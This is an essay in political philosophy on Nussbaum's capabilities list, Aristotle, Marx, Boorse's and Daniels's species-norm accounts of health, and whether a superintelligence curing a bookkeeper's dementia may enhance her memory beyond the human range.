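# Nussbaum's capabilities list, the human species norm, and enhancement by a superintelligence

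## The capabilities list, enhancement, and the question a superintelligence raises

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people live by what they are actually able to do and be. Amartya Sen brought it into economics as an alternative to ranking countries by income or by how satisfied their people feel. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned it into a theory of basic justice. She lists ten capabilities and holds that a just society must secure each of them for every person up to a certain level. She bases the list on an idea of truly human life, and some entries refer explicitly to a human standard.

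Suppose an AI that can cure every disease has a patient with early dementia. It can restore the memory she had at forty, and the same technique, carried further, would triple it. The AI has to decide what it owes her and what it is merely permitted to do for her. Nussbaum's list answers much of the first question, because it includes health and thought. The second is harder, because the human standard in the list can be read in more than one way. It could be a minimum, which makes the tripled memory an extra, or a maximum, which rules it out. It could also be a standard that would shift if enough people changed.

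### Functioning and capability

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well fed. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, illustrate the difference with the standard example of fasting and starving. Someone who fasts and someone who starves have the same functioning, since neither eats, but only the one who fasts has the capability to eat.

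Nussbaum (2008), in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, separates three levels of capability. Basic capabilities are a person's untrained capacities. Internal capabilities are those capacities once training has developed them. Combined capabilities are the trained capacities together with circumstances that let the person exercise them. An educated woman under a repressive regime may have the internal capability to speak her mind, but she lacks the combined capability for free speech because the regime would punish her for it. Only combined capabilities count as success. Dementia damages the bookkeeper's internal capabilities. An AI that restored her memory but left her in a locked ward, with no visitors and no vote, would have treated her dementia well but still fallen short of that standard.

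Nussbaum thinks people have a duty to develop a human capacity only if a life worthy of human dignity needs it. Human beings have a capacity for cruelty, for example, but nobody has a duty to develop it. So the fact that a brain could hold three times as much does not show that anyone should make it do so.

### The ten items

The list appears in nearly identical words in the 2008 essay and in Nussbaum (2003), *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. Its ten headings were still the same in her 2011 book, according to a review, Crooked Timber's *Martha Nussbaum's Creating Capabilities* (2011). Shortened to a phrase each, they are:

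1. Life: living to the end of a human life of "normal length".
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using the mind in a "truly human" way, with education behind it and freedom of expression around it.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, and feel gratitude or justified anger.
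6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of the good and planning a life by it.
7. Affiliation: living with and toward others, and having the social conditions for self-respect.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the world of nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in political choices, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

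"Normal length" is the only phrase in the list that sounds like a measurement. Nussbaum takes "truly human" from Marx and defends it with arguments from Aristotle. In the fourth item she explains it as a way of thinking "informed and cultivated by an adequate education", which concerns how people use their minds and sets no limit on how powerful those minds may be. Elsewhere she uses the language of sufficiency, as in adequate nourishment, shelter and education. None of this sounds much like an upper limit, though the wording alone cannot settle whether the list sets one.

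### The threshold

A just society must secure each capability up to a threshold, the level below which a life falls short of human dignity. Nussbaum holds that a society that fails to guarantee this threshold to all its citizens is less than fully just, "whatever its level of opulence". A surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another, because she thinks a society that neglects one item on the list to promote the rest has shortchanged its citizens. So the AI could not compensate the bookkeeper for the loss of her vote by tripling her memory.

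Nussbaum leaves each nation to set the actual threshold for each capability. *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, her paper for a conference panel in September 2015, says the thresholds should be "strongly aspirational", high but demonstrably not impossible, and expects many of them to change. A person with only the free elementary schooling that Adam Smith admired in Scotland would now be shut out of most jobs, so an adequate education today has to include more. India's Supreme Court ordered every school to serve a midday meal, with guidelines for calories and grams of protein that change with medical knowledge and with what is possible. Free speech is an exception. Nussbaum came to defend a "high and pretty invariant threshold" for it after watching campaigners in India use national history as an excuse for suppressing books. If employers came to count on tripled memories, her reasoning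 about schooling might raise the threshold for the bookkeeper's grandchildren above anything in the present human range.

She also holds that richer nations ought to help poorer ones reach the threshold, but she writes that redistribution should not bypass national democratic processes and national choice, even if it could close the gaps quickly. She has foreign aid in mind, and no existing donor could close the gaps quickly. A superintelligence perhaps could, so her caveat would restrict it much more than it restricts present-day donors.

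Critics complain that the threshold is vague. A hostile reviewer in Public Discourse objects that Nussbaum asks for an "ample (specified) threshold" in all ten areas and then specifies none. Ratti and Graves, who build on her work, also find it unclear where the threshold lies. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* (Roberts, 2013) examines together her claims that each nation should set the level in keeping with its own history and that every nation currently fails to reach it. Nussbaum answers that she offers a template for people who write constitutions and leaves the figures to them. Her work therefore doesn't specify how much memory an AI would owe the bookkeeper.

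### Why the goal is capability

Nussbaum asks governments to secure capabilities and let people decide which functionings to pursue. Her usual example is voting. The Old Order Amish think it wrong to take part in political life, so compulsory voting would violate their convictions, but they can still accept that everyone should have the right to vote.

Nussbaum gives two related reasons. The first is that practical reason, the sixth item, runs through all the others, so a good that leaves no room for choice is damaged. She writes that to be healthy without any say over one's health is to be in "an incompletely human healthy condition". An AI that cured people in their sleep, without asking, would give them health in this damaged form. Her second reason is respect for people who disagree about how to live. Following the philosopher John Rawls, she looks for an overlapping consensus, an agreement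 on political principles among people who hold different views of the good life. Many people who would feel insulted by instructions on how to live can accept a list of opportunities.

One exception is school, which children must attend because adult capabilities depend on it. Another is that government may not humiliate anyone, even with consent. If it gave citizens a dime each and offered to treat them with respect in return for the coin, it would still do wrong by humiliating those who kept it. The philosopher Richard Arneson wants a further exception for health, which would allow governments to push citizens into healthy habits. Nussbaum rejects this and prefers insurance, parks and accurate information, with no penalty for those who live unhealthily. On her view, the bookkeeper may decline even the cure, provided she is fit to decide. Arneson's argument would allow the AI to press the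 cure on her, but not a tripled memory, because his exception covers only health.

The same respect for disagreement keeps the list short. Nussbaum calls it a "partial moral conception", Rawls's phrase. It is partial because it covers only basic entitlements, and political because she proposes it for political purposes and rests it on no doctrine about, for example, the soul. She also treats it as open to revision, by deletion as well as by addition. In Ethics and Economics' *Interview with Martha Nussbaum* (2003), she says that she does not claim the list is exhaustive and that it names only the most urgent things. The 2008 essay states this most plainly, calling the list "not a full account of a flourishing life". Nussbaum differs here from Aristotle, who was content to build politics on a single complete account of the good life. A Catholic, an atheist and someone who longs for a tripled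 memory can all accept the ten items as what everybody should have and still disagree about the rest.

### Treatment, enhancement and superintelligence

Treatment restores a person to species-typical functioning, a biological standard based on how well an organism of a given kind, age and sex normally works. Enhancement raises a person above it. The distinction applies to how a technology is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the example of ankle-strengthening surgery, which treats an injured cyclist and enhances a healthy one. The bookkeeper's single course of therapy does both. It is treatment until she regains the memory she had at forty, and enhancement after that.

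In medicine, the line between treatment and enhancement marks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "an upper boundary of professional and social obligations". Patients have no right to demand enhancement from their doctors, and a fair insurance plan may exclude it. Doctors who provide it have to justify themselves in a way that doctors who set broken bones do not. But these rules limit only what doctors owe. According to the encyclopedia, even where the law forbids physicians to dispense something, it does not immediately follow that anyone who seeks it acts wrongly.

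A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. It matters here for a practical reason. No existing drug comes near tripling anyone's memory, and health systems that struggle to pay for treatment can put off the question of enhancement. They would lose that excuse if an AI could cure every disease cheaply.

The superintelligence could then follow one of three policies. Under the species-typical rule, it secures the ten capabilities only at levels within the human range, so it restores the bookkeeper's memory but goes no further. Under the extended-offer rule, it also provides capacities beyond that range, such as a tripled memory, and makes them available to her and everyone else. Under the personal-choice rule, each person decides whether to go beyond the human range and in what direction. The bookkeeper may decline enhancement under either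 of the last two rules. However, the extended-offer rule requires the AI to work out which capacities are worth providing and see that people can get them, while the personal-choice rule leaves that judgement to her.

### Floor and ceiling

The word "only" in the species-typical rule is ambiguous. If it sets a floor, the AI has done all it owes the bookkeeper once it has restored her memory. It may triple her memory if she asks, but she has no grounds for complaint if it declines. If "only" sets a ceiling, the AI must refuse her request even when granting it would take no resources and leave nobody else worse off. The floor reading is compatible with personal choice, while the ceiling reading conflicts with both of the other policies.

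Nussbaum's theory sets a minimum level for each capability. In an interview about poverty, ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes her subject as a "minimum threshold conception of justice". If c is a person's level of a capability and t is its threshold, justice requires that c ≥ t for every person and each of the ten capabilities on her list. An upper limit u would add a second condition, c ≤ u. The first condition does not imply the second or indicate what u would be.

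Nussbaum's treatment of freedoms points the same way. She argues, against Sen's praise of freedom as such, that a society must sort freedoms by their importance. Some are basic entitlements, like the vote. Others are bad because they undermine those entitlements, like the freedom of industry to pollute beyond a certain point. Still others are trivial, like the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, which justice does not require and which does not subvert justice. A capacity missing from the list may therefore be harmless. To forbid the bookkeeper her tripled memory, one would have to show that it undermines basic entitlements, for instance by pushing other people below their own thresholds. That argument would concern the memory's effects on others and would not depend on the human range.

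The 2008 essay is better evidence still, because Nussbaum discusses the matter directly there. She finds the rhetoric of "nature" "singularly unhelpful" in debates about sport, because sport depends on tennis rackets and vaulting poles. She would ban steroids on the grounds that they damage health and put pressure on athletes who would rather not take them. She also objects to talk of a "natural" lifespan, noting that life expectancy in ancient Greece was about 35 years. She calls prolonging life "a very good thing" but condemns prolonging it for a privileged few while ignoring the many who die early. Unless she contradicted herself within a few pages, the phrase "normal length" in the essay's appendix therefore describes a minimum that everyone must be able to reach. She calls these remarks preliminary and says that she has made no sustained study of bioethics.

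Some theories of sufficiency do more than set a minimum. Axelsen and Nielsen, who combine the capability approach with such a theory, distinguish a positive thesis, that bringing people above some threshold is especially important, from a negative thesis, that inequalities above it are irrelevant. A weaker alternative to the negative thesis holds that such inequalities matter, but much less. Nussbaum's minimum needs only something like the positive thesis, and even the negative thesis would not support a ceiling. If inequalities above the threshold are irrelevant, the fact that the bookkeeper remembers more than her neighbours is no reason to stop her.

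One passage in Nussbaum does suggest an upper limit on enhancement. Arguing in 2003 against Kant's separation of human reason from the animal body, she writes that our kind of dignity could not belong to a being that "was not mortal and vulnerable", just as a diamond could not have the beauty of a cherry tree in bloom. If the list protects that dignity, an enhancement that abolished mortality or vulnerability might remove what the list is meant to protect. But an invulnerable being might still have another kind of dignity, as a diamond has its own kind of beauty. The passage hardly applies to the bookkeeper, who would be just as mortal with three times the memory. An offer to end ageing and disease for good would be a harder case.

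## Truly human functioning: Nussbaum's argument from Aristotle and Marx, 1990 to 1995

Nussbaum wrote about an offer to end ageing and death well before she turned to bioethics. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso promises the shipwrecked Odysseus that he will never age or die if he stays with her, but he asks to go home to his wife. His choice is central to *Transcending Humanity*, the last essay in Nussbaum's collection *Love's Knowledge* (1990). Two more essays on what makes a life human followed. In *Human Functioning and Social Justice* (1992), she turned her answer into a list of capabilities. In *Aristotle on Human Nature and the Foundations of Ethics* (1995), she defended Aristotle's way of arguing about human nature against the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Her later list of ten capabilities grew out of this work.

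### Essentialism from the inside

Essentialism about human beings is the view that every human life shares certain defining features. It had a bad name in 1992, when its opponents linked it, as Nussbaum put it, with "an ignorance of history" and with deafness to women and minorities (quoted in Goldin 2026, *Human Nature and the Transhuman*). Nussbaum granted that earlier accounts of the human essence had often taken the white man as their model. But she thought that people who gave up the idea altogether could no longer criticise anything. If they refused to say what human beings need, they would have no answer to an anthropologist she had heard at a development conference, who regretted that smallpox vaccination had wiped out the Indian cult of Sittala Devi, the goddess to whom people prayed for protection from the disease.

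Nussbaum responded by separating two versions of essentialism. She rejects "metaphysical realist essentialism", which holds that the human essence exists in the world whatever anyone thinks of it, and that a good enough investigator could discover it. She defends an "internalist essentialism", on which people who examine human history and thought from within can still reach "a more or less determinate account of the human being". The essential features are those that people, after examining their own lives closely, judge a life must have to be human. Nearly everyone is born with an appendix, but it is not essential in this sense, because nobody thinks that removing it makes a patient less human.

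So the judgment draws on biological facts, but they don't settle it. In the 1995 essay Nussbaum calls her notion of human nature "internal and evaluative", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* builds its account of her position on that phrase. She writes in the essay that an ethical theory of human nature should force us to decide, by our own ethical judgment, "which beings are fully human ones". A brain scan could not show whether the bookkeeper with the tripled memory was still living a human life. People would have to judge that from what the life contained.

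Philosophers disagree about how to classify Nussbaum's account. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, counts the 1995 essay as a powerful argument for Aristotelian naturalism, which grounds ethics in the kind of creature we are. Kallhoff (2017), in *Realistischer Humanismus*, argues that Nussbaum explicitly declines this position, along with the cruder naturalism that derives values from natural science. Goldin objects to Nussbaum's claim that the account is "emphatically not metaphysical". He thinks she relies on too narrow an idea of metaphysics and avoids the question of why such different cultures agree. For her political purposes, however, Nussbaum needs only the agreement, not an explanation of it.

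### From stories to a list

Aristotle's argument starts from function. If the function of an eye is to see, a good eye sees well. In the same way, if human beings have a characteristic function, a good human being performs it well, and Aristotle says this function lies in reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, evolutionary biology has no room for the idea that reason completes the human form. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, finds that Nussbaum keeps Aristotle's starting point, that an individual's good depends on the essential properties of its species. She changes how those properties are identified.

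Nussbaum proposes to study "a wide variety of self-understandings of people in many times and places". Her main evidence is "myths and stories that situate the human being in some way in the universe". Many of these place human beings between the beasts and the gods. People who hear a story about a god who loves a mortal, or a monster who can talk, have to decide what separates such a creature from themselves. Nussbaum collects from these decisions both the abilities that set human beings apart from other animals and the limits that come with belonging to nature. In other writing of these years she adds two everyday questions, when we say that a person's life is over although the body still works, and how we recognise strangers from distant places as human in spite of every difference. She thinks people's answers converge a good deal.

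The 1992 essay then describes the general shape of a human life and, in a second stage, names for each feature the capability that a society should secure. Nussbaum calls the result a "thick vague" conception of the good. It is thick because it covers ends in every area of life, whereas Rawls's "thin" account was limited to all-purpose means such as income and liberties. It is vague because each society can fill in the details differently. The table shows both stages beside the later list.

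| Feature of a human life (1992) | Capability (1992) | Where it goes in the later list |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Living to the end of a complete life, as far as possible | Life |
| The body: hunger, thirst, need for shelter, sexual desire, movement | Health, food, shelter, sexual satisfaction, moving about | Bodily health and bodily integrity |
| Pleasure and pain | Avoiding useless pain, having pleasant experiences | Part of senses, imagination and thought |
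| Perceiving, imagining, thinking | Using the senses, imagining, reasoning | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Helpless infancy | Attachment to people and things outside oneself | Emotions |
| Practical reason | Forming an idea of the good and planning a life | Practical reason |
| Affiliation | Living for and with others | Affiliation |
| Ties to other species and nature | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | Other species |
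| Humour and play | Laughing and playing | Play |
| Separateness | Living one's own life, in one's own surroundings | No item of its own |

The last row only partly matches the tenth item on the later list, control over one's environment. Nussbaum added that item's political rights and right to hold property after 1992.

### Two thresholds

The 1992 account has two thresholds. Below the lower one, a life is so impoverished that it is not a human life. Between the two, a life is recognisably human but not a good human life, as when a girl's family keeps her out of school. Nussbaum says that public policy should aim at the higher threshold, since a government that only kept its citizens recognisably human would have achieved very little. The threshold in her later theory developed from the higher one.

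The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three thresholds in Nussbaum's 2006 book *Frontiers of Justice*, with a "fully human life" as the middle one. Its example of a life below the lowest threshold is that of anencephalic children, who are born without most of the brain. Nussbaum argues explicitly that having human parents is not enough to cross that threshold. Her later idea of a species norm, which she worked out for disability and for other animals, makes this way of drawing the boundary considerably harder to defend.

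The lower threshold also applies at the end of life. In her 2008 remarks on longevity, Nussbaum favours prolonging life until it becomes "nothing like a human life at all", as in a persistent vegetative state, or until a mentally fit person, free from undue pressure, chooses not to go on. A patient in a vegetative state has lost abilities, so the first limit lies at the bottom of the human range, and she sets none at the top, where the bookkeeper's extra memory would be.

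### Limits as part of the account

The first column of the table includes mortality, hunger and pain, and these limits could serve as a boundary at the top. Nussbaum imagines meeting a being that looked human but could not die, and another that could die but felt no aversion to death. She thinks we would not recognise either as human. If c is again a person's level of a capability, and m the minimum for a life that is human at all, such a life must satisfy c ≥ m for each capability and must also have the characteristic limits. On the 1992 account, then, a being can stop being human by losing a limit as well as by losing an ability.

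This test classifies but does not prohibit anything. It concerns the complete absence of a limit, so someone who lived for 150 years and dreaded dying would easily pass.

Nussbaum's attitude to the limits themselves is mixed. She describes human life as partly a struggle against them. Nobody wants to be hungry or in pain, but people would choose to get hungry and eat over a life with neither hunger nor meals. She finds the wish for immortality peculiar, because the new life would have such different aims that the person who wished for it might not survive the change. She therefore looks for humanly good ways of countering each limit but does not recommend abolishing any of them.

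The later list no longer includes the limits as separate items, largely because its purpose had changed. It states what governments owe their citizens, and a government can owe people food but not hunger. A second reason is that Nussbaum came to want principles that people of different faiths could share. Many of them hope for eternal life and could hardly accept a public doctrine that implied this hope was confused. Mortality remains only in the phrase "normal length" in the first item and in her 2003 remark that human dignity belongs to a mortal and vulnerable being.

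The absence of separateness from the later list is a loss for anyone thinking about enhancement. In 1992 it meant that each person lives one life and feels her own pain and nobody else's. An offer to merge several minds into one would directly conflict with it. An objection based on the later list must appeal to practical reason or affiliation instead, as Goldin does when he uses Nussbaum's essentialism to argue for limits on transhumanism.

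### What Marx adds

Nussbaum takes from Marx a standard for how people exercise the capabilities on her list, though the list itself would look much the same if she had read only Aristotle. In his manuscripts of 1844, Marx describes a starving man for whom food no longer exists in its human form. The man gets his calories, so by a crude measure he functions, but nothing distinguishes his eating from an animal's. He has lost what Nussbaum calls "truly human functioning", in which a person's own reason and ties to others shape what she does. For this reason, in 1992 Nussbaum adds affiliation alongside practical reason as a capability that organises all the others. On her view, a meal, a job or a love affair without the two is less than human.

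Marx also supplies the idea that a rich human being is one who needs many different activities. Nussbaum's refusal to trade off one capability against another fits this idea well.

She also uses him against the Stoics, the Greek and Roman school that based human dignity on reason alone. As Nussbaum tells it, they thought money, health and even one's children had no true worth. Cicero describes a Stoic father who heard that his child was dead and replied calmly that he had always known the child was mortal. The Stoics believed that dignity needs nothing from the world, and they did not object to slavery because they thought a slave's soul stays free. Nussbaum answers that people depend on the world to develop and use their capacities. Imprisonment does not reduce a prisoner's worth, but it harms him because it stops him from using capacities that deserve to be used.

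By the standard taken from Marx, an enhancement that gives someone more power need not make her functioning more human. If an employer tripled the bookkeeper's memory to store client records in it, and she had no say in what went in, her functioning would be closer to the starving man's than it was before. The same memory would meet Marx's standard if she used it for her own purposes.

### The Cyclopes

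Homer's Cyclopes are one-eyed giants who talk, keep sheep and make cheese. They have no assemblies or laws, and each rules his own household and ignores the others. When Odysseus asks one of them, Polyphemus, for hospitality, Polyphemus eats several of his men. Polyphemus has speech and a roughly human form but lacks affiliation, and Nussbaum takes it that Homer's audience sees at once that this is not a human way of living. Aristotle mentions the Cyclopes in the same discussion in the *Politics* where he says that someone who has no need of a city must be either a beast or a god.

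Polyphemus is also far stronger than any human being, and he closes his cave with a rock that twenty-two wagons could not move. But his strength is not why he fails Nussbaum's test, and a Cyclops who welcomed guests and sat in an assembly would do much better on it. The example therefore gives a reason to object to enhancements that weaken people's ties to one another, but not to those that only increase their powers. A superintelligence could produce something like the Cyclopes without making anyone stronger, by giving every person a household that met all their needs and left them no reason to deal with anybody else.

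### Calypso's offer

Odysseus concedes that Penelope, being mortal, cannot match the immortal Calypso in beauty or height. He still wants to go home and says he will endure another shipwreck if a god sends one.

Nussbaum argues that readers understand this choice and would be disappointed if he stayed, because what they admire in him depends on the conditions he would be giving up. Nobody can be brave without something serious to lose, and Homer's gods risk almost nothing. An athlete's achievement depends on a body that tires. Justice presupposes people who need things and can deprive one another of them, which is why Aristotle thought it absurd to picture the gods making contracts and returning deposits. An immortal Odysseus would therefore have a different kind of life, with other goods in it, rather than a longer version of his present one, and Nussbaum doubts that it could be better for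 *him*.

The example is flawed because accepting Calypso's offer would also mean losing his wife, son and kingdom, and Odysseus might refuse on their account alone. A superintelligence could offer immortality to the whole household and let them all stay in Ithaca. The case against accepting would then depend entirely on the claim that human goods need mortality, which is weaker than it looks. People who never aged could still drown, lose a friend's trust or see a child go to prison, so they would have plenty of occasions for courage. They would still need rules of justice if two of them wanted the same house. Only a being whom nothing could harm would have lost the conditions that Nussbaum describes, and a cure for ageing and disease would not make people invulnerable.

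Williams's own argument against immortality does not depend on a human standard. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973) he discusses a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for three centuries and has become bored and cold. Williams thinks any person with a definite character would eventually run out of reasons to go on living. If he is right, the argument holds for long-lived beings of any species.

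The story also bears on who should decide. Calypso has kept Odysseus on the island for years and lets him leave only because Zeus orders it. Nussbaum draws no political lesson from this, but a reader who admires his refusal has a reason to want such offers to be free and refusable, as they would be under the personal-choice rule. Admiring his refusal is not by itself a reason to forbid the offer.

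### Wishing a friend to be a god

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle asks whether I should wish my friend to become a god, since friends wish each other the greatest goods. He answers that I should not, and Nussbaum makes this argument central to her 1995 reading. To wish someone well as a friend is to wish her good for her own sake, so the good must be one that she can have as the being she is. If she became a god, she would no longer exist, and I would have wished the good to somebody else. I should therefore wish her the greatest goods that a human being can have. Aristotle holds this even though he thinks the gods' life is better than ours. He makes the same point about oneself when he says that nobody would choose to have every good thing if they first had to become someone else.

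A future is good for a person only if that person is still there to live it. If being human is essential to her, no non-human future can be good for her. The general principle is hard to dispute, but the premise that being human is essential is open to dispute and needs support from an account of what is essential to a person. Nussbaum's account rests on judgments of value, so the argument works only against changes that remove something people judge indispensable to being who they are. It therefore has little bearing on ordinary enhancement, as the bookkeeper's case shows. With a tripled memory she would still recognise her husband and recall their wedding, possibly better than he does. Her dementia is the greater threat to her survival as the same person, so the argument favours treating her quickly.

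The principle also applies only to someone who already exists. Aristotle's puzzle concerns a friend who would leave a human life behind by becoming a god. It gives no reason against parents or doctors altering a child's genes before birth, because the child would have no earlier human life to leave.

### Rising within human life and leaving it

Nussbaum wrote *Transcending Humanity* partly in answer to the philosopher Charles Taylor, who had asked whether her admiration for vulnerable human goods left any room for the wish to rise above ordinary life. She replies that people can transcend their ordinary condition within human life, by becoming more perceptive, generous or skilled than most people ever are. She sees an enormous amount of room for this and thinks of it as going deeper into one's humanity. But she thinks it is incoherent to wish to leave behind the basic conditions of human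 life and take up the life of a different sort of being, as if that were a higher life for us.

Struggling against limits belongs to the first kind. Nussbaum does not want people to stop fearing death or give up on medicine, because a life without that struggle would not be human either. A sprinter trains for years to run faster, but she would gain nothing from a device that set her down at the finishing line. By this test the bookkeeper's cure is a human improvement, and the tripled memory probably is too, since people already use and value their memory. A drug that left the bookkeeper as calm as the Stoic father at the death of a child would take her out of human life, even though it would require no superhuman power.

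Nussbaum welcomes gains such as an extra decade of life, and no single decade turns a long human life into something else. But enough of them might, particularly if people stopped expecting to die. She can say what would be lost at that point, but her distinction does not specify how far a person may go towards it. A superintelligence applying the distinction would have to ask people that question as it went along.

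### Does "human nature" add anything?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that Aristotle's ethics depended on an account of nature that anyone could reach from outside ethics, and that showed a certain kind of ethical life to be the natural completion of human powers. Williams thought that modern science offers no such account, so Aristotle's ethics had lost its foundation. In her 1995 essay, published in a volume of papers on Williams's work, Nussbaum agrees with him about science but disagrees about Aristotle. On her reading, Aristotle never looked for a foundation outside ethics and argued from people's own deepest judgments.

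Williams, replying in the same volume, still doubted that human nature could do much to support ethics. He suspected that human beings are something of a mess, because their culture developed so fast that no form of life is likely to suit them entirely. Nussbaum's reading also creates a difficulty for his opponents. If human nature is a fact we can find without relying on ethical judgment, nobody has found one that shows us how to live. If we need ethical judgment to find it, it can't be an independent basis for that judgment.

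Louise Antony made that second point against Nussbaum in *Natures and Norms* (2000). She objects that a human nature already built from values cannot then support those values, though she does not deny that facts about people matter to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Nussbaum's method ends with much the same doubt about what the concept of human nature contributes.

Katzer raises a related doubt from political theory about whether Nussbaum's comparison of self-understandings could lead to the liberal rights on her list, such as religious freedom and equal political participation. He thinks her later appeal to an overlapping consensus may lead to them, but only because it relies on a notion of dignity that already contains a strong claim of human equality. In his view, that equality comes from a moral standpoint and cannot be drawn from an account of what is good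 for human beings.

Nussbaum (2000), in *Aristotle, Politics, and Human Capabilities*, responded to Antony and three other critics. She did not change her position on the central point, accepting both before and after the exchange that her account is evaluative from the beginning and that this is not a defect. In 1995 she wanted an ethical theory of human nature, and in 2008 she still said that capacities "have to be evaluated" before any of them can ground a claim. She expects to justify the account by revising principles and considered judgments against each other until they agree.

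That answers the charge of circularity, but it does not show why she needs the word "human". Nussbaum begins to explain this in the 1992 essay, where she invents a planet called Textualité. Its settlers have left Earth to escape patriarchal authority and "binary thinking" and to enjoy the free play of difference. She argues that they would lose compassion and respect, because both depend on seeing another person's suffering as something that could happen to a being like oneself. On this argument, the idea of a shared humanity identifies whose lives should be judged by the list. It also limits which values can be used to judge them, since a value held by only one culture or one philosopher will not count as human.

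This seems a fair defence of the concept for Nussbaum's original purpose, which was to stop governments from treating some people as less than human. It is much less useful to someone citing human nature against enhancement. The settlers of Textualité lose their compassion because they stop recognising one another, and nothing in the story depends on how long they live or how much they remember. If the bookkeeper asks why she should not have the tripled memory, "it would not be human" only restates a judgment that her life would lack something valuable. Anyone who gives her that answer has to say what it would lack, and she may be a better judge than they are of whether that would matter to her.

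## Normal function and genetic enhancement, 1977 to 2002

Doctors and insurers separate treatment from enhancement with a biological standard that is supposed to need no value judgments, unlike Nussbaum's account of human nature, which includes them from the start. Christopher Boorse, an American philosopher of medicine, gave the standard its best-known definition in 1977. Norman Daniels, who wrote on justice in health care, then used it to limit what a society owes its members. In 2000 Daniels and three colleagues published a book applying it to genetic engineering, and Nussbaum's review of that book contains her most direct statement on enhancement.

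### What counts as normal

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) defines health as the absence of disease. Boorse judges whether someone has a disease by comparing her with a reference class, the members of her species who share her sex and age group. The normal function of an organ or process is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a beating sound, because only the pumping helps keep people alive. A person is healthy if every part of her body is ready to perform its normal functions, when the occasion arises, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that takes some function below that level. Someone with haemophilia has a disease even if he never cuts himself, because his blood is not ready to clot.

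Let e be the efficiency of one function in a person, μ its average in her reference class, and d the distance below average that still counts as normal. Health then requires e ≥ μ − d for every function. Boorse admits that only convention can fix d, but he thinks this seldom matters, because most diseases cause deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. On his account, the species norm sets a minimum for health but no maximum. A long-distance runner's heart works far better than average and is perfectly healthy, and a bookkeeper with three times the usual memory would be healthy too.

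Boorse's standard of normal function may be lower than the bookkeeper would like. Her reference class is women of about her own age, so a healthy memory for her is one typical of that age. If an AI restored the memory she had at forty, it would take her past that level, and the last part of what she considers her cure would be enhancement. Boorse accepts this consequence. His definition does not count a decline as a disease if it comes from within the body and is typical of old age, though he concedes that some medical authorities disagree.

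Boorse insists that whether a condition is a disease is a matter of fact. Haemophilia is a disease and the inability to regrow a severed arm is not, because human blood typically clots and human arms do not grow back. If humans typically regrew their limbs, a person who couldn't would count as diseased. Whether a condition is bad for someone, or worth treating, is a separate question. Cowpox was a disease even when catching it protected people from smallpox, and being short can make a life worse than a minor allergy does without being a disease. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, denies that Boorse can keep values out of his account. The dispute is largely about the reference class, the group with which a person is compared, because Boorse needs a reason for defining it by age and sex and not in some other way.

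Boorse also asks whether health could be more than the absence of disease. If every gain in function made people healthier, the Bionic Woman, a television heroine with mechanical parts, would be healthier than anyone alive. His main objection is that treatments for disease all aim at normal function, while improvements beyond it have no single goal. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows, and biology gives no basis for choosing between the two. He writes that such ideals are "not discoverable, but only advocable". He would make an exception for improvements that do not reduce any other function, and thinks that exercise may be one for most people. A tripled memory would qualify if it met that condition.

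### From normal function to what a society owes

Boorse did not intend his definition to settle who should get treatment. Daniels took up that question in 1985 with a model that drew on Rawls, which *Normal Functioning and the Treatment/Enhancement Distinction* (2014) describes. Rawls held that people with similar talents and ambition should have similar prospects, whatever families they come from. Daniels observed that disease, like poverty, can ruin a person's prospects. In his model, a person's fair share of opportunity is the set of life plans that their talents would open to them if they were healthy. Disease reduces that share and health care restores it, so health care has a stronger claim on public money than most other things people want.

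The same reasoning limits what a society owes a person. Once she functions normally, she has the share that her talents allow, and on this argument nobody owes her better talents. The limit depends on Daniels's narrow idea of disease. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, contrasts this idea with the World Health Organization's definition of health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". If that were the goal of medicine, almost any enhancement that made someone happier would count as therapy, and the bookkeeper could claim her tripled memory from her insurer.

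The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for this way of drawing the line. One is that vaccines strengthen the body's defences beyond what is normal, yet people generally regard them as ordinary medicine. Daniels can answer this because, in *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000), he counts anything meant to prevent or cure disease as treatment. But on this view, if a larger memory would delay a second dementia, some of the bookkeeper's extra memory would count as prevention, and an AI could raise her memory well past the human range while still treating her.

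The encyclopedia's other difficulty is that a champion whose injury reduces her to average ability would seem to have no claim to treatment, since she is still within the normal range. Boorse's version avoids this because he looks at the parts of the body as well as at overall performance. He imagines a man who cannot lift a heavy weight, either because he has ordinary strength or because he is a strong man whose adrenal glands are failing. The man's performance is the same in both cases, but he has a disease only in the second.

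### Johnny and Billy

That distinction looks much less attractive when applied to two short boys, a case Daniels and others used to test it. Both are eleven and will probably grow to about 160 centimetres. A brain tumour has left Johnny without enough growth hormone, while Billy has normal hormone levels and very short parents. Injections might help either of them, but on Daniels's model only Johnny has a disease, so only he has a claim on the health system. Neither boy is responsible for his height, and their classmates are as likely to tease one as the other.

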